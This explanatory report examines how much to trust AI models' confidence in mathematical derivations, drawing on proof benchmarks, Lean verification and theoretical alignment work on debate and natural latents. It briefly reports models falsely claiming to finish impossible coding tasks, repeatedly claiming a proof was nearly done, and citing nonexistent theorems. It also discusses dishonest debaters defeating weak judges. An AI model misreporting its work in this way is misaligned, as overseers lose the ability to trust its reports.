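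ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one invariant distribution. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless, and the proof established a stronger intermediate result than the human solution had. The UCLA system listed several conditions that would imply uniqueness and stated that it had not shown that any of them held. Momus proved only that an invariant distribution exists, which mathematicians already knew, and disclosed the gaps in the rest of its argument.

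ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete and unconditional proof. The proof required a certain property to hold from every starting point, but the published result it cited guarantees the property only for *almost* every starting point. Ruling out the possible exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. A reader who trusted only confident, unconditional claims would have accepted this incorrect proof along with a correct one.

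False citations caused other failures. On Problem 4, which Larry Guth of MIT contributed, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a nonexistent theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers. The supposed theorem was nearly the same as the statement to be proved. On Problem 3, ChatGPT and the UCLA system both relied on a comparison between weighted and unweighted sums of coin tosses, and both credited the supporting lemmas to papers that don't contain them. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA system's version of the comparison. A slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version is an open conjecture.

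The academic systems were supposed to check their citations, but the organisers still saw many failures. The UCLA system cost $637 to run on Problem 3 and failed in much the same way as ChatGPT, which cost $16. This fits the earlier evidence that verifiers built on similar models share errors. The referees also noticed that the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, so the amount of detail in a proof is a poor guide to its reliability.

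### A penalty for wrong proofs

The third batch, from October 2026, gave systems a reason to abstain. Referees scored each submission from −1 to 1, and a withheld answer scored 0. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, explains that the design counts the burden of reading an incorrect proof as part of the result. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability *p* of being right expects

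$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

and should submit only if *p* is above one half. In the second batch a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof, so it had no such reason to hold back.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results, counting a score of 0.5 or more as correct. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and MerLean four. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. Humanize, an open-weight system, got none right.

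Siege probably avoided some penalties by abstaining, but the answers it did submit were not especially reliable. Its success rate on them was 60%, lower than GPT-6 Astra's or ProofCouncil's on all ten problems. ProofCouncil must have solved at least four of the five problems that Siege skipped. However, ProofCouncil and Astra had an advantage because they could search the web and Siege could not. According to the survey, the second and third batches should not be pooled into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

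### What a Lean proof settles

Expert refereeing relies on people noticing errors, whereas the proof assistant Lean checks every inference with a program called the kernel, which its developers keep small enough for people to audit. If the kernel accepts a proof, a reader doesn't need to rely on the confidence of the model that wrote it or on a verifier's opinion.

As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) puts it, acceptance establishes the formal statement relative to the definitions and axioms in use. This leaves two possible sources of doubt. The formal statement may not mean what the author says it means, and the proof may assume something that nobody has proved. If *F* stands for a faithful statement and *A* for true assumptions, and if the kernel works correctly, then

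$$P(\text{claim is true}) \ge P(F)\,P(A \mid F)$$

For example, a reader who is 95% sure that the statement is faithful and 90% sure of the assumptions should be at least about 86% sure of the claim, however long the proof is.

Some assumptions are easy to detect. Lean has a placeholder that makes it accept a result without proof, which people use while a proof is unfinished. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs because they relied on this placeholder, although all 44 had compiled. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, including this placeholder. The list omits assumptions written into the theorem itself, so someone has to compare the theorem with the announced result. A Lean proof of "If X holds, then Y" may be valid even though the announcement claimed Y alone.

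The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well formal checking can work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His checks also covered a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

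Mathematicians could settle whether the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis by reading a few lines and the definitions behind them, and the length of the proof hardly affected this check. The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers that is closely tied to the distribution of primes. The hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from known zeros at the negative even numbers. Mathlib, Lean's main library, had contained definitions of the function and the hypothesis for years. Its contributors had also proved familiar facts about the function, such as its value of π²/6 at 2, which a wrong definition would be unlikely to reproduce.

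### Errors in formal statements

Most research theorems have longer statements and less familiar definitions. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated statements from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. They then ran three AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which led to corrections for 11 of the 50 papers. For seven others, the audits showed that the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

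Even after human review, 22% of the papers had a faulty formal statement. Such errors are also common in FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements that has merged 511 corrections, or about one for every seven statements.

An accidentally false formal statement can be noticed because no one manages to prove it. An error that makes a statement too easy is harder to notice, since a prover may succeed quickly and report a solution to a hard problem. By October 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 corrected Annals statements, which is good evidence that those 40 are not false but little evidence that none is too easy. A 2026 audit described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including theorems that were true only because their conditions could never be met.

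Back-translation is one way to look for such errors. A model is given only the formal statement and translates it into ordinary mathematical language. A person or a second model then compares the translation with the original informal statement. If the formal version of First Proof's Question 2 allowed a different *W* for each *π*, the back-translation would too, and a reader could see the difference without knowing Lean.

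Back-translation works less well when the error is inside a definition. Given a definition named "prime", a back-translator will probably write "prime number", even if no number satisfies the definition, as was the case in the early Isabelle work on quadratic reciprocity. The translator would have to expand each definition and test it on examples, such as whether 7 counts as prime. Lean's conventions can also mislead, because its subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero. There, 2 − 3 equals 0, and "*n* − 1" in a formal statement may not mean what it does on paper.

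Barkallah and colleagues added a similar comparison to their verifier for informal proofs. A model checks whether the theorem in the submission matches the assigned problem before examining any steps. Aletheia B's answer to Problem 5 of the first batch, which used an outdated meaning of a technical term, shows why this check is useful. But the check cannot help when the assigned problem is itself wrong, as with the misworded conjectures L2 and L30.

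### The Connes rigidity counterexample

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. One can build a von Neumann algebra from a group, but this algebra of operators often loses much of the information about the group. Connes conjectured that, for certain especially rigid groups, the algebra still determines the group. A counterexample consists of two different groups of this kind with the same algebra.

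According to OpenAI's account, an internal model found the arguments, people wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats the link between the manuscripts and the Lean proofs as an essential part of the assessment. A manuscript could contain a bad step that the formal proof avoids, or claim more than the formal theorem states. When the results came out, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem.

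A second counterexample supports the conclusion that Connes's conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in _ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity_, found it independently at the same time, with assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou's paper does not check OpenAI's construction, and both arguments came from models by the same developer. But the conjecture could be true only if both counterexamples were wrong.

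Zhou's counterexamples disprove Connes's original rigidity conjecture. Zhou explains that specialists had come to regard this version as too broad and had turned to a narrower one about a special class of groups called higher-rank lattices. A reader who learned only that "Connes' rigidity conjecture is false" could easily conclude that the narrower conjecture had also been disproved.

Zhou's result also has a Lean version that relies on assumed inputs. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formal proofs, lists it as a "conditional formalization", which means the kernel certifies that the conclusion follows from stated assumptions. Those assumptions need support from elsewhere, and readers can tell from the label that they should look for them.

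A dispute about fidelity has also arisen over OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites a preprint whose authors argue that parts of the announced proof do not faithfully match the Lean versions. The dispute concerns what the formal proof covers and does not suggest that Lean accepted an invalid step.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

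On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical articles, each naming only "OpenAI" as its author. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that OpenAI's models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. He objects that people treated the problems as solved the same day, long before mathematicians could check the solutions.

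According to OpenAI's notes on the collection, the articles' results are at different stages of verification, and about 42% of the main ones have Lean formalisations. For the rest, a reader has to rely on the written argument and whatever review OpenAI carried out. This information doesn't include a probability that each paper is correct, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated the release was.

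First Proof's 30 referees met for two days to assess 39 submissions, or about a day and a half of expert time for each. At that rate, assessing all 722 manuscripts in the collection would take about 1,100 days of expert work, and more if they are longer than First Proof's limit of 12 pages.

Mistakes in the written arguments may be common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, examined eleven OpenAI preprints on prominent problems. These preprints may overlap with the October release. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the theorems were mostly right even though some steps in the proofs were wrong. The eleven papers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the result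 would be compatible with a true error rate as low as 72%.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also missed an error in a draft about the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, despite making twelve separate checks between them. OSVerify found the error, which affected three places, using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra. How a system organises its checking can therefore matter more than having the newest model. In another manuscript, OSVerify found a major error, GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and the new version passed three further AI reviews. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. However, these are selected successes, and a referee that objected to everything would also have caught all these errors.

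When a result has a Lean proof, the proof may cover less than the announced result. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes one of the October results, a counterexample to Kaplansky's direct finiteness conjecture. The conjecture says that if *ab* = 1 for two algebraic expressions built from the elements of a group, then *ba* = 1 as well. OpenAI's construction gives a group and two such expressions for which *ab* = 1 but *ba* ≠ 1.

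An earlier theorem of Elek and Szabó implies that such a group is not sofic, which means roughly that finite permutations cannot approximate it. The Lean statement does not include this important consequence, so anyone relying on it must also trust the earlier theorem and its application here. The repository contains a formalisation of one companion result but not of another. A reader could easily assume that the Lean label on the main result covers everything announced with it.

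### The argument over human reading

People disputed whether machine checking could replace human reading of proofs long before language models existed. In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, explaining it to each other, simplifying it and using the result in other work, which tends to expose errors. The three expected that long formal verifications of computer programs would never go through this process, because nobody would want to read them.

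Friedman takes a similar position on the October release. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim until they are convinced they can't. They can learn from a certificate that a refutation would fail, but they don't gain the understanding that comes from attempting one.

Those who trust formal checking can reply that the kernel is small, that many people have examined it, and that new proofs can build on a large shared library of results the kernel has already checked. The evidence from 2026 supports trusting formal checking to determine whether an argument is valid. Developers and panels of models both missed errors in informal proofs, while the Lean community certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day.

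The social process still matters for deciding what the computer has proved. Mathematicians trust the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis partly because many of them have used the definitions behind it. They have not used a new definition that a model writes for a single theorem, and the Annals translations show that even careful experts get formal statements wrong. Friedman's point about understanding also still holds, since a reader can be nearly certain that a theorem is true without understanding why.

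## A model judging its own derivations in theoretical alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Nobody can experiment on such systems yet, so some researchers prove theorems about simplified mathematical models of them. The proofs are ordinary mathematics, but most of the definitions are new and few people read the work closely. A theorem also helps with safety only if it applies to real AI systems. No study appears to have measured how well models' confidence tracks the correctness of derivations in this field. The available evidence comes from research on other mathematics and a few documented cases.

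### Debate protocols and natural latents

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judge. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the documentation of a Lean proof, the original theory showed that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly short computations can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to include problems far too hard for the judge alone. But this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. Irving (2023) announced the Lean version in *Formalizing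 a theoretical AI safety result*, where he called the theorem "fairly simple".

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when one agent can express its concepts in terms of another's. Their two agents make the same predictions about their environment but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Suppose the agents see two photographs of the same traffic light. The light's colour is a natural latent because it accounts for what the photographs have in common and either photograph reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that one agent can always translate a latent of this kind into the other's terms.

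Real latents satisfy these conditions only approximately, and they may include irrelevant randomness, such as a coin toss recorded alongside the colour. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that one can always remove the randomness at a limited cost. Let *X* and *Y* be the observations, *V* any latent, and Γ a latent without randomness, computed from *X* and *Y*. The conjecture is that some constant *C* works for every distribution. For each distribution there is a Γ such that, for every *V*,

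$$I(X;Y\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X)+H(\Gamma\mid Y)\;\le\; C\,\bigl[I(X;Y\mid V)+I(V;X\mid Y)+I(V;Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

The first term on each side is the information that *X* and *Y* still share once the latent is known. The other terms, such as *H*(Γ | *X*), measure the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing only *X* or only *Y*.

### The parts of the claim

A model could be confident in this result in four different senses, and the evidence on proofs is not equally relevant to each.

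| Part of the claim | In the natural latents result | Relevance of the evidence on proof confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as a latent, and how to measure its error | Limited, because no grader can mark a definition correct |
| Theorem | One constant *C* covers every distribution | Partial, through research on errors in formal statements |
| Proof | The derivation of a particular *C* | Direct |
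| Application | AI systems have concepts that the theorem describes | Almost none |

The choice of definitions can determine whether a theorem is true. After an early lemma failed, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) proved a similar one using a different measure of error. The post leaves open whether the whole theory should switch to the new measure ("We aren't sure"). A model could be rightly certain of that proof without knowing which measure is better.

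*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives two distributions that are close by a standard measure but have very different natural latents. So although the theorem about identical predictions is correct, two AI systems whose predictions nearly match might still have concepts that don't translate into each other.

The debate theorem has the same weakness despite its Lean proof. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that when current models argue back and forth, they become less accurate after a few turns. Nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that current oversight methods would keep working for superintelligent systems, and certainty about the 2023 theorem doesn't help much with that problem.

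### A human proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their conjecture in August 2025, with a constant of 9. It depended on a lemma from their post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The lemma's proof first shrinks all the errors by making the latent usually uninformative, then uses an approximation for small errors. For distributions *P* and *Q*, the approximation is

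$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\approx 2\sum_x\bigl(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\bigr)^2$$

where the left side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly *Q* predicts outcomes drawn from *P*. The approximation requires *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) to be nearly equal in proportion, and the shrinking step doesn't bring them any closer in that sense. If *P* gives a rare outcome 100 times the probability that *Q* does, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximate one, however rare the outcome becomes.

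Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood discovered the mistake while trying to improve the constant. Their numerical search found a distribution that violated the bound, with a ratio above 10. One of them spent a full day looking for a rounding error in the code, because they had worked through the proof carefully and "felt confident of every step". Wentworth and Lorell had also seen such violations and dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen and Harwood then repeated the calculation with symbolic algebra software, and the violation remained. Later counterexamples made the ratio arbitrarily large, so the lemma is false for every constant.

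The specialists involved wanted to get the proof right and were still wrongly confident in it, so false confidence in a derivation is not unique to language models. A single number that didn't fit was better evidence than their confidence in the individual steps. Wentworth and Lorell then estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, but the main theorem turned out to be true.

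A language model helped with a replacement lemma soon afterwards. The lemma concerns a distribution *P* that nearly satisfies two conditions. Let *Q* be the result of forcing *P* to satisfy the first condition, *S* the result of forcing the second, and *R* the result of forcing the first and then the second. The lemma is that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,R)\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,S)$$

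The proof has two parts. The left side equals *D*(*P* ‖ *S*) + *D*(*S* ‖ *R*), and *D*(*S* ‖ *R*) can't exceed *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), because averaging two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart. Each part takes a few lines of algebra that anyone with the background can check in minutes, so the model's confidence hardly matters.

### A proof that its author had not read

Lorell's *Redux* (August 2026) announced a Lean proof of the conjecture with *C* = 1771, after about a month of work with frontier models. Lorell had not checked the proof's internals carefully and called this both a drawback and a selling point of using Lean. Readers therefore had to decide whether the formal statement was the intended one and whether to trust Lean's acceptance of the proof.

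One commenter had formalised the same conjecture by hand before the post appeared. A short piece of connecting code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of the commenter's version, which is strong evidence that the statement is right. The commenter also ran the proof through Comparator, a tool that is harder to fool than Lean's usual check. Another commenter asked a team of Sol and Opus models to look for exploits or a mismatch with the theorem, and they found none. This is weaker evidence because it depends on the models' judgment, and someone replied that reading AI-written text might influence the models that review it.

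Lean itself is also worth checking. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from Trail of Bits, reported a bug that let a bogus short proof of the theorem pass in Lean 4.33.1. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, so Lorell's proof almost certainly went through an affected version. Nothing suggests that the proof exploits the bug, but rerunning it in a patched version would take little effort.

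Commenters, working with several models, later reduced the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and finally to below 7. They also showed that the best possible constant is above 2, so Lorell's numerical estimate of about 1.838 was too low. A numerical search can refute a bound by finding a violation, but it may miss the worst case.

### What the models got right and wrong

The same discussion describes another researcher who had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable on the conjecture. The model claimed a similar result with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust it and asked for a Lean proof, but gave up after a week of hearing that only a couple more sessions were needed. By then the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times. Since the theorem is true, Fable's argument may have been close to correct, but the researcher couldn't tell from its claims of success.

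Claude Opus 5 did better when it tried to refute a stronger conjecture that a commenter had proposed. In this conjecture, *X* and *Y* must share no more information given Γ than given *V*, and only the remaining errors may grow by a constant factor. Opus took *X* to be a fair coin and *Y* a copy of it that is wrong with probability *q*. The latent *V* reveals *X* with probability *λ* and otherwise reveals nothing. *V*'s remaining error is *λh*(*q*), where *h*(*q*) is the uncertainty in one toss of a coin with bias *q*.

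A constant Γ explains nothing about *X* and *Y*, so it violates the new requirement. Every other Γ has an error of at least *h*(*q*). This is because the four possible pairs of values can be arranged in a square, with an edge between two pairs that share a value of *X* or of *Y*. Separating the two ends of an edge adds *h*(*q*)/2 to the error, and any division of the four corners separates the ends of at least two edges. The ratio of the errors is therefore at least 1/*λ*, or 100 when *λ* is 1%, and no fixed number bounds it in every case. The commenter accepted the refutation.

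Opus also did not overstate its claim. It pointed out that the counterexample did not contradict the proved theorem, and said of extending the method to more than two observations, "I wouldn't assume it's free." It noticed that the general theorem in the public files still had the constant 1771, although a contributor was already announcing 698.

People also made that kind of mistake about statements. One commenter, relying mainly on GPT-5.6, posted a Lean proof for any number of observations and was satisfied with the formal definitions. The commenter then realised that the theorem covered latents recoverable from all but one of the observations, not the intended latents, which are recoverable from any single observation. A later version covered both kinds.

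These cases can't supply an error rate, because they come from one small group of problems and people are more likely to post a striking success or failure than a routine one. But they fit the pattern in other mathematics, where a model's claim to have finished is weak evidence and a short counterexample or a formal proof is much stronger.

### Whether proofs are the favourable case

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) divide research tasks into "crisp" and "fuzzy" ones. Experts reliably agree on what is correct in crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, but may disagree in fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future system's behaviour. They argue that human judgment on many fuzzy questions is systematically flawed.

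A model's confidence should probably be most reliable for proofs, because developers can reward correct proofs in training and check the model's confidence against expert verdicts or Lean. They have only human judges' impressions to assess, for example, an argument that a definition captures what people mean by honesty. Training on those impressions rewards arguments that seem right, including ones whose errors the judges miss. If a model's confidence is unreliable even for proofs, it deserves less trust for arguments that lack a good standard of correctness.

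But models might recognise the difference and be more careful when they know no proof is possible. Opus's caution about extending the result is a small example. Models don't always show such care, however. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

Coding tasks have clear-cut failures, so this test doesn't show how a model behaves when a definition is subtly unsuitable. A model might well state lower confidence in arguments where this can happen, but readers also need its confidence to be higher for the good arguments than for the bad ones, and nobody can measure that without knowing which are good. The argument from proofs is therefore a better guide to how much to rely on a model's confidence than to how confident the model will sound.

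Bowkis and colleagues propose gathering data by testing models on completed projects whose results appeared after the models' training data ends, or on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. A collection of alignment lemmas that were later corrected would suit the first approach, but the field has few such lemmas.

### Whether researchers can delegate the work

Researchers disagree about how much theoretical alignment research to hand over to models. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers conceptual research harder to evaluate than experimental research, though he thinks automating experiments may help with the conceptual side. He also distinguishes judging research by its output from judging it by the process that produced it. For example, someone who can't follow a string theory paper might still have reasons to trust how it was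 produced. Lean lets people judge a proof by its output alone. They depend more on the process when judging definitions and applications, and a model's good record on proofs only modestly supports its judgment there.

A reply to Carlsmith on LessWrong is more pessimistic. It argues that developers can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by things like revenue, whereas people must judge alignment themselves and may get it wrong. Developers can also usually recover from a failed attempt to improve capabilities and try again. Alignment research may therefore be inherently harder to automate than capabilities research, and hard work might not make up the difference.

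Others think formal methods change the situation. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* argues that models are making machine-checked proofs easy enough to produce for wide use, while granting that it is hard to specify what to prove. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others launched in 2026, also expects theory to allow more automation, because proofs help researchers filter out false progress. Its founders value one proof as highly as a thousand experiments, and a "pseudo-proof" as highly as several hundred. The resampling lemma is a reason to doubt the estimate for pseudo-proofs, since it was one and a single calculation refuted it. Resolution's plan allows for such errors by combining theory with experiments, and its founders write that even a formal proof would leave room for more evidence, because their theories will be simplified.

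A second model can help only if it can find the flaw. Irving described experiments by Beth Barnes in which people debated physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the context. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the error. The honest debater might suspect a flaw but be unable to say where it was when challenged. Irving says researchers still have no good solution. A long informal derivation presents the same difficulty, so a reviewing model may raise no objection only because the derivation is hard to check.

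Errors can also survive when every individual paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the safety of a new system but share an assumption. If the assumption were false, all ten arguments would fail, so someone who counted the papers as independent evidence would be overconfident. Ten Lean proofs that share a bad definition would have the same problem, and rechecking the proofs wouldn't reveal the bad definition.

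Researchers are moving towards delegating part of their work to models. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion from March 2026, a colleague of Lorell's called models "almost always useless" for anything novel. Lorell's proof came five months later, but people had already supplied the definitions and the exact conjecture. Paul Christiano makes a similar distinction in *Returning to ARC* (2026), about rejoining the Alignment Research Center, which tries to explain mathematically why neural networks behave as they do. He expects models to automate more of the centre's technical work, but warns that their conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. The centre's plan also depends on two conjectures: that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, and that finding one for a neural network is feasible. He gives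 the second less than even odds, and proofs of smaller results won't settle it.

For now, people can reasonably have a model search for proofs of precise statements, or counterexamples to them, if they check the results by some means other than the model's confidence. The case for letting a model choose the definitions, or judge whether a theorem applies to a real system, is much weaker.

### What to ask of a model

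A careful user who can't check every line of a derivation could still ask the model to do the following:

- State the theorem, with every definition and assumption, and list any differences from the result it is announcing. This would have helped with the proof for the wrong kind of natural latent and with the gap between 698 and 1771.
- Give separate probabilities that the theorem is true, that this proof is correct and that the result applies to the system in question. The 2025 proof was wrong although its theorem was true.
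- Report partial progress, and name the smallest remaining gap, if it has no complete proof. In the study of open conjectures, a procedure with this instruction produced accurate final reports, despite very poor forecasts.
- Search for counterexamples to each important lemma, including extreme cases, and recompute any violation exactly before blaming rounding. Two pairs of researchers dismissed violations of the resampling lemma.
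- Put the derivation into self-contained modules for a fresh conversation to check, preferably with a different model. Models tend to miss the same errors when they reread their own work.
- Produce a Lean proof if the result matters enough, list its axioms, and run it through a patched version and a second checker. A person should still compare the formal statement with the intended one, as a commenter did for Lorell's theorem.
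- Identify the assumptions that this result shares with others supporting the same conclusion. Without that list, a user could count the same evidence several times, as in the example of the ten papers.
- Describe an experiment whose outcome would show that the theorem doesn't apply to the real system. The debate theorem has a formal proof, but only experiments could reveal that current models lose accuracy after a few turns.
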